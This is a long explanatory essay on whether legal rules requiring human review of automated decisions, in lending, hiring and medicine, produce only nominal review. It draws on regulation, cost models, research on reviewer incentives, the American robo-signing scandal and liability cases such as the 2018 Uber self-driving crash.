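# Do human oversight rules encourage merely nominal review of automated decisions?

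## What do human oversight rules require, and when is a review only nominal?

A human oversight rule is a legal or supervisory rule that requires a person to review an automated system's output, or that treats the system more leniently if a person does. These rules now apply to credit, hiring, welfare benefits, medical software and insurance claims. One of the most detailed is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including hiring and credit checks.

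Human oversight rules all rest on the hope that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Critics object that a firm can often comply by employing someone who approves whatever the software recommends. Some also argue that the rules encourage firms to do this. Testing that claim requires a way to tell real review from nominal review.

### One refused loan, two reviewers

Suppose a bank's software refuses a self-employed translator a loan of €8,000. Her score falls below the cut-off because a credit database lists a previous tenant's unpaid debt under her address.

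The first reviewer has to clear 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives him a little over a minute for each. His screen shows only the score, the word "refuse" and a button to confirm. He cannot open the database entry, and he has to write to his manager to reverse a refusal, so he presses the button. The second reviewer has twenty minutes and can see the entry, including the debtor's name and date of birth. She knows that matching by address can cause this kind of error, and she has the authority to approve a loan of this size, so she approves it. If the debt had been the translator's own, she would have confirmed the refusal, and her review would still have been genuine.

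The man's review is nominal because it takes place on paper but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. He would have signed whatever the file contained. A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The reviewer needs all four. Twenty minutes would not have helped the first reviewer without access to the entry, and access would have helped him little if he did not know what a false match looks like.

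Regulators have written similar lists. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from Britain's data protection regulator, describes a meaningful reviewer as someone who assesses the decision while the outcome can still change, can influence it, has the authority to alter it, has suitable training, and considers the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain fully automated. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, California's test requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Neither list sets a minimum time per case, although time is the condition a firm can most easily reduce.

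Researchers add that effective oversight also depends on what the reviewer is trying to do, which is harder to write into law. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) set out to derive general conditions for effective oversight, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four from this line of work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to authority and to information that the reviewer can understand. A loan officer who has both may still approve the system's decisions without reviewing them if their bonus depends on files closed per hour.

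The same process can include both meaningful and nominal review. *Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on recruitment tools, describes a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' material but only glances at the red candidates' material before rejecting them. The manager has made the decisions about the green candidates, but the ICO considers the red candidates to have been rejected by the software. Describing the process as "a manager reviews all applications" would hide this difference, so anyone judging the review has to look at individual decisions.

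### Why a low override rate proves little

The most obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change or reject. But a conscientious reviewer of an accurate system will rarely override it, so a rate near zero doesn't prove that the review is nominal. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is more informative. Here are three invented reviewers, each with 1,000 loan decisions.

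| | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 20 | 18 | 2% | 90% | 4 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 38 |
| Carla | 200 | 60 | 50 | 6% | 25% | 160 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate. Anna finds nearly all the errors, while Ben finds one and overturns 19 correct decisions, so the bank would have done better without him. Carla overrides three times as often as Anna and still misses 150 errors.

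The last column is included because a reviewer could reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring part of oversight as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to spot signs of a problem. Performance on such a task depends on false alarms as well as hits.

A very low override rate can still be evidence of nominal review if someone has independently measured the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that generative models write and test, says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is right only if the operator has seen enough cases. If the software errs once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer of 500 has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors (0.999 to the power of 500), so zero overrides may be correct. If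 it errs in 5% of decisions, the chance that 200 decisions contain no errors is below one in 20,000, so a reviewer who has overridden none of them has almost certainly missed an error. The ICO's early position allowed for this. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the regulator was concerned about reviewers who routinely agreed with the system *and* could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

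Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In lending this is often impossible, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A firm or regulator can avoid this problem by planting errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did this with programmers supervising an AI coding agent. Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three, and each round included one task with no defect, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect. The researchers recorded how thorough participants thought they had been (perceived oversight), how they looked for evidence (behavioural oversight), and whether they found and dealt with the planted defect (effective oversight). A bank could test its reviewers in the same way by planting a false debt entry.

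Most of what is known about oversight in firms is of the first kind. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 2% of organisations using AI reported no oversight at all and 84% said they check its outputs, a group that would include both of the bank's reviewers.

### Threshold rules and duty rules

Some oversight rules are threshold rules, which exempt a decision or product from stricter requirements if a human is involved. For example, California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the state regulator (CPPA, *FSOR Appendix B*). Others are duty rules, which require human review and apply regardless of the review's quality. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive (Council of the EU text), for instance, lets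 borrowers whose credit assessment involves automated processing demand an explanation, give their own view and have the creditor review the decision.

The two laws treat the translator's refused loan differently. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the refusal may fall outside it if a human reviewer's involvement is real enough. The credit directive applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, so the translator keeps her right to a review even if a bank employee signs off on the refusal. However, the article granting that right sets no standard for the reviewer's time, training or authority, so the bank could send her complaint to the man with the button. The right is also new: member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), and as late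 as October the EU was giving Spain two months to adapt its law (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos*, 2026).

The two kinds of rule give firms different incentives. A threshold rule rewards human involvement with an exemption. Lawyers point this out, as in a National Law Review article telling companies that sufficient human involvement lets them avoid "burdensome compliance activities" in California. The regulator then has to police what counts as "sufficient". A duty rule offers no exemption, but a firm may look for the cheapest person who satisfies the text.

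Rules also differ in the role they give the human. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 as requiring a person to take part in the decision itself, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring an overseer who monitors the system and can intervene. Such an overseer doesn't have to review every case, so her silence on a particular loan is not a sign of nominal review, though it would be if she were supposed to decide that loan.

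### Green's survey

The best-known study of these rules as a group, Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), covers 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were guidance from governments or bodies they had appointed. The other ten were manuals, policies and court cases about two disputed American tools: risk scores in criminal justice, and a system that screens families for child welfare investigations in Allegheny County. Green sorted the documents by the role they give the human. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require that the human contribution be "meaningful".

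Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He writes that the vast majority of research supports this, although *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls the findings mixed and cites tasks in which people and software together decided more accurately when the software narrowed the choice to a few options. His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that if the overseer cannot catch errors, the policy gives false reassurance, lets agencies adopt flawed and controversial algorithms that might otherwise have met more resistance, and shifts blame for the harm onto junior staff. Green calls this a regulatory loophole and would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution that wants the algorithm.

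In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto find it unclear why human intervention makes automated decisions more legitimate under EU law. They ask whether a person's mere presence is supposed to imply accountability.

Green's survey covers governments, although he notes that some of the documents and much of his analysis also apply elsewhere. The larger limit is that legitimation is a causal claim. Policy documents can show that a law permits an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it, but not how many agencies would have gone without the algorithm if that option had not been available.

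### What would show that the rule is to blame?

A human oversight rule causes nominal review if, all else being equal, the review would have been better without the rule or the firm would not have automated the decision without it. Poor review under a rule shows only that the rule failed to secure good review.

Whether the rule harmed the translator depends on what the bank would have done without it. If the bank would have let the software refuse people with no reviewer at all, the rule has cost it a salary without helping her, but it has not made her worse off unless the signature discourages her from complaining. The rule did cause harm if the bank would have paid for a few good reviewers, because it loses money when it turns away sound borrowers, and the rule led it to replace them with many cheap ones. It also caused harm if the bank would have kept its loan officers because its board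 would not have accepted automated refusals without a human name on them.

For threshold rules, "without the rule" can mean that the strict regime disappears altogether, or that it stays but human involvement no longer exempts a decision from it. A bank might drop its nominal reviewer in either case, but in the second it would also have to give borrowers the full set of safeguards. An argument against the exemption is therefore not necessarily an argument against the regime.

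Two rival explanations for nominal review do not depend on the law. The first is that the firm would have economised on review anyway. The ICO observes that recruitment tools are "explicitly designed to reduce human labour", and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets push officials towards routine acceptance. The second is that the reviewer cannot do better, for example because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The two are easy to confuse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in Ford School, 2025), which fits the first explanation because an employer can change the schedule.

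The ICO's recruitment findings show how hard it is to choose between the explanations from the outside. Most employers told the regulator that their tools merely supported decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools were making them. That label spares an employer the legal safeguards, which fits the view that the rule rewards nominal review. It fits just as well with employers who bought a tool to save time and sincerely believed that their managers were reading everything. Better evidence would include:

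- A change in the law while firms and software stay much the same. Britain has just had one. The ICO's impact assessment explains that recent reforms replaced a prohibition on solely automated significant decisions, which had exceptions, with a duty to provide safeguards. Open automation has become easier, so firms that kept a nominal reviewer only to escape the prohibition should start to drop the reviewer and declare the decision automated. Firms that were merely saving money on review have less reason to change anything.
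- The same firm and tool on both sides of a legal line. If reviewers are equally hurried where no law rewards their presence, the law is probably not what hurries them.
- Internal records of why the firm added a reviewer, and who set the minutes per case. A lawyer's memo recommending a sign-off to stay outside a regime points to the rule; a staffing budget that predates any legal advice points to economy.
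- Planted errors under good conditions. If reviewers with ample time, full files and real authority still miss most of them, a better incentive for the firm will not be enough.
- Rates of adoption with and without an oversight rule. This is the evidence that Green's legitimation claim needs, and it has to include the organisations that considered an algorithm and decided against it.

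## Why might a firm choose nominal review?

The simplest reason is that nominal review is cheap. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, wrote that companies wanting to avoid the GDPR's consumer protections "merely need to institute human review departments". He added that a firm with enough staff to review every decision faithfully would not need the software, since they could make the decisions themselves. If a loan officer takes fifteen minutes to decide an application by hand and ten to check the software's answer properly, automation saves the bank only five minutes.

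### What each option costs

A firm can let its software decide alone, add a nominal reviewer, or pay for meaningful review. The yearly cost of each option is:

labour + (uncaught errors × the firm's loss per error) + (probability of detection × penalty)

The last term is what the firm can expect to pay for breaking an oversight rule.

A hypothetical lender's software makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1,250 of them wrong. Reviewers cost $60 an hour. Meaningful review takes ten minutes per decision and catches 1,000 of the errors, while nominal review takes ten seconds and catches none. Each uncaught error costs the lender $200, mostly in lost business.

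| | Labour | Loss from uncaught errors | Total before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Nominal review | $16,700 | $250,000 | $266,700 |
| Meaningful review | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |

Without a rule, the lender would choose no review. If a rule requires some review, nominal review costs about $783,000 a year less than meaningful review. A regulator with a 5% chance of catching the lender would therefore need a penalty above roughly $15.7 million ($783,000 divided by 0.05) to make meaningful review cheaper.

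Meaningful review may still be worth its cost if we count the savings to customers as well as to the lender. If each error also costs a customer $2,000, catching 1,000 of them saves customers $2 million, twice the wage bill. But the lender pays the wages and the customers get most of the benefit.

The penalty needed depends heavily on the two numbers that are hardest to know:

| Firm's loss per error | 1% chance of detection | 5% chance | 20% chance |
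|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $98.3m | $19.7m | $4.9m |
| $200 | $78.3m | $15.7m | $3.9m |
| $500 | $48.3m | $9.7m | $2.4m |
| $1,000 | none needed | none needed | none needed |

When an error costs the lender more than about $983, meaningful review is cheaper than nominal review. Above $1,000, it is also cheaper than no review, so the lender would choose it without a rule. The same firm may choose different levels of review for different decisions. A bank that wrongly approves a loan may lose the whole sum, while a bank that wrongly refuses one loses only the profit it would have made. It could sensibly pay for careful review of approvals and only nominal review of refusals, although the refusals are what applicants want reviewed.

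These calculations assume that the lender weighs a possible fine by multiplying its size by its probability, and that the lender could pay it. A lender with $5 million in assets has little reason to fear a $15.7 million penalty more than a $5 million one, because either would take everything it owns. A later section covers the fines regulators have actually imposed for token review under the GDPR.

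### A missing reviewer is easier to see than a careless one

The detection rate discussed so far applies only to nominal review. A regulator can find out that a firm has no reviewer by asking for the reviewer's name. To show that a reviewer is careless, it has to know what the reviewer looked at and which outputs were wrong. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm and wrote *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, likewise argues that a regulator can hardly observe the capability that Article 14 of the AI Act demands, and mostly sees procedure, such as who got the job and whether they had training.

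Suppose the regulator catches a lender with no reviewer 90% of the time and a lender with a careless reviewer 5% of the time, and imposes the same penalty for both. A penalty of about $20,000 is enough to move the lender from no review to nominal review, because nominal review costs only $16,700. The penalty must reach $15.7 million to move the lender to meaningful review. At any penalty between those figures, the lender's best choice is nominal review. This is the main reason to expect oversight rules to move firms from no review to nominal review but not to meaningful review.

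More inspection narrows the gap, but perhaps not steadily. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to flag violations, and finds that partial investment can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is especially severe when the flags need human review and the regulator has too few staff to do it.

### When a rule could make review worse

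In the example so far, the rule has wasted $16,700 and left customers no better or worse off. It can make review worse only if it changes something else about the firm.

A firm might choose nominal review because trained reviewers are scarce. Suppose that, with no rule, the lender has its staff spend ten minutes on each of the 5,000 decisions where its software's confidence is lowest. That takes 833 hours. If a new rule requires a person to review all 100,000 decisions and the lender can't or won't hire, the same 833 hours allow only 30 seconds per file, and the careful reviews disappear. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Moehring recommends fully automating decisions where the software's confidence is high and sending people to the harder cases, instead of keeping a person nominally involved in everything.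 A lender free to hire would keep its careful reviews, which pay for themselves if they catch enough errors, and add ten seconds of review for each of the other 95,000 files.

A rule could also lead a firm to abandon meaningful review if the reviewer's signature reduces the cost of errors. Suppose each error costs the lender $1,100 because customers and journalists are harsh when machines refuse loans, which makes meaningful review worth paying for. If people become more forgiving once "a loan officer reviewed this decision" appears on the letter, and the loss falls to $200, nominal review becomes more profitable. The next section, on liability, considers whether courts are also more lenient toward a firm with a human reviewer.

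The rule may also weaken another firm's effort. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for sale. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a low minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the developer can stop investing, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the shortfall.

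A made-up example shows how this can make the product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2, split equally between the two firms, and each firm's cost in dollars is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units, for a total of 1, and makes a profit of $0.75. If a regulator requires the specialist to bring total safety to at least 0.8 and the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.8 units. The specialist still makes $0.16, so it stays in business. The developer earns $0.80, more than it did without regulation, so it prefers to add nothing, and safety falls from 1 to 0.8. A minimum of 1 or more could not lower safety this way, because any product that reached the market would have to meet it.

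A vendor of lending software might likewise put less work into accuracy once every bank has to employ a reviewer. If so, oversight rules could do more damage than the model suggests. Laufer and colleagues assume that strict penalties force the specialist to reach the minimum. A nominal reviewer only appears to make up for the vendor's reduced effort.

A rule can also improve matters with a fairly small penalty. Suppose each error costs the lender $950. Meaningful review then falls just short of paying for itself, so without a rule the lender has none. Under the rule, choosing nominal over meaningful review would save the lender only $33,000, and at a 5% chance of detection, a penalty of $667,000 is enough to outweigh that saving. The rule works here because errors already cost the lender almost enough to justify meaningful review. It has the least effect on errors whose cost falls almost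 entirely on other people, which are the errors customers most need it for.

### Reviewers have incentives too

The $1 million counted above as the cost of meaningful review pays for reviewers' time, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file without checking it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study an employer who cannot see effort and pays reviewers based on how often the final output is correct. Effort makes a difference only when the software is wrong, so the more accurate the software, the less a reviewer gains by checking. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the software's error rate. The researchers prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

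At the invented lender, the software gets 1.25% of decisions wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a decision catches 80% of those errors, which raises the chance of a correct decision by one percentage point. Those ten minutes cost $10, so the lender would have to offer a bonus of $1,000 per correct decision to make the effort worthwhile. If the software erred a tenth as often, the bonus would have to be $10,000.

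Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for each one they catch. If the lender plants an error in 5% of files and pays a $250 bonus for each one caught, a diligent reviewer earns an average of $10 per file, however good the software is. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Employers can also observe more of a reviewer's work than they can in the model. A bank, for example, can log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long.

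Their result extends earlier work by two Wharton professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm facing this problem may rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. If an oversight rule forbids the firm to rely on the AI entirely, nominal review is the closest alternative.

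With better software, nominal review is not always a loss. If the lender's software made only 125 errors a year and meaningful review caught 100 of them, the lender and its customers would save $220,000 in total, but the extra labour would still cost $983,000. A rule requiring meaningful review of every file would be hard to defend on these figures. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional who can pay to check an AI's advice. They find that society can do without the checking once the technology is accurate enough, but that before then an improvement can lead the professional to stop checking too soon.

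AI may also attract reviewers who don't intend to do the reviewing themselves. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, in which a scholar can decline to review a paper, accept and let AI do the work, or accept and read it. When AI is poor, the less conscientious scholars decline. Once it passes a certain quality, they accept and let it do the work, so the journal has more reviewers but less effort from each on average. Similarly, some firms that would not otherwise have automated a decision might do so if a nominal reviewer makes the automation look respectable. Green fears that government oversight policies will have this effect.

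### Symbolic compliance and audit as ritual

A firm could end up with nominal review while believing that it was complying, even without a cynical manager. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman, who spent decades studying how employers responded to civil rights law, explains how this could happen. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* describes her articles of 1992 and 1999, which found that employers responded in many different ways at first. Some responses then spread because they successfully signalled effort against discrimination. The 1999 article calls the grievance procedure a "rational myth".

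In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) developed this into a theory of how organisations shape the law meant to govern them. The statute is vague about what counts as compliance, so personnel managers and lawyers fill the gap with policies, offices and complaint procedures, which other employers copy. As these structures become common, judges start to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they work. In the lender's case, the 5% chance of detection would fall over time, because the regulator would come to accept the reviewer's job description as proof of review.

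Oversight rules look vulnerable to nominal compliance because "meaningful" is vague, it is hard to measure how often reviewers catch errors, and many consultants sell compliance programmes. But Edelman's evidence comes from workplace discrimination, so applying it to algorithms is an extrapolation.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors had moved from examining the work itself to examining an organisation's systems for controlling it. In his account, organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and the audit reassures outsiders without giving them much information about quality. An auditor at the lender might confirm that all 100,000 files carry a reviewer's initials. Spatola similarly says that review of government AI risks becoming "procedural theater". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*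 (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", and its recommendations include minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. An inspector could check a budget more easily than a reviewer's attention, though reviewers could still be idle for some of the budgeted time.

### The case for a floor

Defenders of mandates can accept much of this and still prefer a weak rule to none. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that managers don't always do harm when they turn law into internal procedure. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) draws on the book to raise the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

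One defence of human review rules is that even a nominal reviewer gives others a way to challenge the firm. When a firm says a person reviewed a case, it makes a factual claim, and a lawyer can ask that person what they did. A firm with no reviewer makes no such claim, so it has broken no promise when its software wrongly refuses someone. On this view, the rule also gives courts a minimum standard to enforce, which litigation can raise later, and gives employees who want more time per file an argument to take to their managers.

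The floor argument and Edelman's theory change the cost model in opposite directions. Edelman expects courts to become more accepting of the signature, which would lower the chance of detection. According to the floor argument, the signature would create evidence and so raise that chance. The experience of American mortgage lenders around 2010 tested both arguments.

### Robo-signing

When an American homeowner stops paying their mortgage, a company called a mortgage servicer usually handles the foreclosure for the loan's owner. Some states require the foreclosure to go through a court. Mortgage holders in those states often have to prove the debt and the default through notarised affidavits, according to *Mortgage Foreclosures* (GAO, 2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office. *Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010), testimony to Congress by a volunteer lawyer in Maine, explains that under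 the federal standard, which most states copy, a servicer seeking judgment without a trial must have the affidavit signed by someone with personal knowledge of the facts.

The people who signed these affidavits were in much the same position as someone reviewing an algorithm's decisions. They vouched for large numbers of computer records that someone else had produced, and their employers wanted the cases finished.

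One such person was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, part of the company later called Ally. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that he was responsible for checking 10,000 foreclosure cases a month and admitted that he never read the paperwork. In a month of 168 working hours, that is about one case a minute. According to Cox, who questioned him under oath, Stephan compared the figures with a computer screen but did not know how they got there, look at the attached documents, or appear before the notary who certified that he had appeared.

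Cox thought the reason was cost, since paying Stephan a low wage to sign was cheaper than training enough staff who knew the loans. Servicers paid their outside lawyers a flat fee per case, with bonuses for speed. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined 14 large servicers and came to a similar view. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) criticised the companies for putting speed and cost ahead of accuracy, and found that most had too few staff. The largest handled more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month.

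Servicers were unlikely to get caught. Cox estimated that judges rejected more than 75% of servicers' motions when his project's volunteers or local legal aid lawyers opposed them, but that fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of around 4.5%, close to the invented lender's 5%, and a servicer that failed usually lost only the motion. GAO found that regulators had rarely looked at foreclosure practices, partly because they did not think these practices put the banks in serious danger. The servicers' internal audits also missed the weaknesses, according to Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011.

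In 2006 a Florida judge had already found that GMAC submitted false testimony in an affidavit of this kind. The judge penalised the company and ordered it to prove that it had changed its practices. GMAC's legal staff issued a new policy, but Cox says that the company never followed it, and that the employee whose false affidavit had led to the order later became Stephan's supervisor. The cost model predicts this behaviour when the penalty is far below the savings.

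GMAC had been filing such affidavits since at least 2004, and the practice became a national scandal after lawyers for homeowners questioned signers under oath. Cox took Stephan's testimony in June 2010, in a case about an $85,000 foreclosure, and sent the transcript to other lawyers. GMAC asked the court to stop him and to penalise him for spreading it. The court refused and penalised GMAC instead. By then the company had halted evictions in 23 states. According to HUD OIG (2012), the US housing department's inspector general, Bank of America announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. In April 2011 regulators took formal action against all 14 servicers. In February 2012 the five largest, including Ally, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Much of that sum was relief for borrowers, and the settlement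 also covered other abuses, so the total was not a penalty for the signatures alone.

People still disagree about how much harm the signing did. GMAC called it a "procedural error" and said the affidavits were factually accurate (*GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, National Mortgage Professional). Regulators' examiners read about 2,800 files and found the borrowers seriously behind on their payments. Errors in the affidavits' sums were typically under $500, and nearly half went against the borrower. The examiners found only a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped. Cox calls GMAC's claim to have made no mistakes incredible, and cites an Ohio homeowner who had not defaulted but whom GMAC tried to foreclose on three times. The examiners did not analyse full payment histories, so they could have missed borrowers whom a servicer's own errors had pushed into default. If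 most affidavits were roughly right, careful reading would have saved the servicers very little, which helps explain why they did not pay for it.

The case is weak evidence that the affidavit rule made review worse. Cox had represented banks under the same rule in the 1980s and 1990s, and remembered preparing affidavits honestly. The business had changed since then. Investors had bought up the loans, servicers earned most by foreclosing fast with few staff, and the volume soared from 2007. GMAC's practice began before that surge, so overload alone doesn't explain it, and cost-cutting fits better. The rule then determined how servicers cut costs, because in states where foreclosures go through court, they could not foreclose without somebody's signature.

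In the end, the episode supports the floor argument more than Edelman's argument would suggest. For years judges accepted the signatures, as she would expect. But the oath also allowed Cox to question Stephan and show that the statements were false. In about half the states at that time, lenders normally foreclosed without going to court. GAO notes that servicers in those states did not usually have to file evidence of the default with anyone, and that a homeowner who wanted to see it had to sue first.

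## Does liability push firms towards real review or away from it?

Lawsuits can make uncaught errors more expensive for a firm, which favours meaningful review in the cost model. But a reviewer's signature might make errors cheaper for the firm if courts treat a bad decision as the reviewer's mistake rather than the firm's.

Most of the evidence on how liability affects review comes from medicine, where errors injure people and patients sue. Loan refusals are a poor source of evidence because courts in many countries rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

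### Who pays for a missed bleed?

Suppose a hospital's software marks a brain scan as normal. A staff radiologist signs the report after ten seconds, missing a bleed that a careful reader would have seen, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that made the software.

The claim against the radiologist would be for negligence, which means causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. When software only assists, most legal experts still consider the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A doctor could also be negligent for ignoring an AI tool if it becomes a normal part of good care.

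The hospital would normally be liable too. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it gave the radiologist only ten seconds per scan.

The claim against the software company would rest on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Under its strict form, the patient has to prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. The company would naturally reply that a radiologist was supposed to check the result. According to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, courts in the UK and Ireland seemed reluctant, as of 2020, to hold developers liable for medical AI because the clinician made the final decision. *Governing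 Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the patient may struggle to prove what caused the error if nobody can explain how the software reached its answer.

American law gives makers of prescription drugs and medical devices a special version of that reply, the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about its product's dangers, but when patients can get the product only through a doctor, most states let it warn the doctor instead, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient can't hold the manufacturer liable for failing to warn. Many courts also side with the manufacturer when the warning was poor but the doctor never read it, because a better warning would have made no difference.

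A company selling scan-reading software could try the same defence by telling hospitals that the software may miss small bleeds and that a radiologist must read every scan. The doctrine assumes that doctors use their own judgement, but the company would not have to show that the radiologist did so. The doctrine generally doesn't protect against a claim that the product was badly designed. Courts would also have to accept that the doctrine covers such software, which may depend partly on whether the software counts as a medical device (discussed in a later section).

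### A person to take the blame

Critics of human oversight worry less about these doctrines than about who tends to be blamed in practice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage that followed. Elish, an anthropologist, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. The human may bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally", according to the same summary.

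The best-known prosecution of such an operator took place in Arizona. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

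The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the US, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the main cause (Motor Authority). It found that her phone had distracted her. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

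Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked, so she had far more control than the loan reviewer who could only press "confirm". But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine for hours in case she had to intervene. Both Vasquez and Uber contributed to the death, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, more than two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

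### How much liability does a signature move?

Uber's settlement shows the weakness in the argument that firms use reviewers to escape liability. An employer that has to pay for its staff's negligence saves nothing by blaming the employee. For example, if a hospital proves that its own radiologist was careless, it helps the patient prove a claim against the hospital.

In England, too, the National Health Service pays the damages in negligence cases, while doctors can face professional consequences themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a report by the ethicist Sokol that NHS Resolution, which handles the service's negligence claims, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which can end a doctor's career, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Radiologists seem to expect much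 of the responsibility for harm from AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for such harm, and another 41% thought the radiologist would share responsibility with the manufacturer.

A reviewer's signature can still reduce what a firm pays when the reviewer works for someone else. Many American radiologists belong to independent practices, and a hospital is not automatically liable for a contractor's negligence. A bank that outsourced its reviews could likewise try to pass claims to the outsourcing company. The signature can also help a software maker by letting it blame the radiologist who signed.

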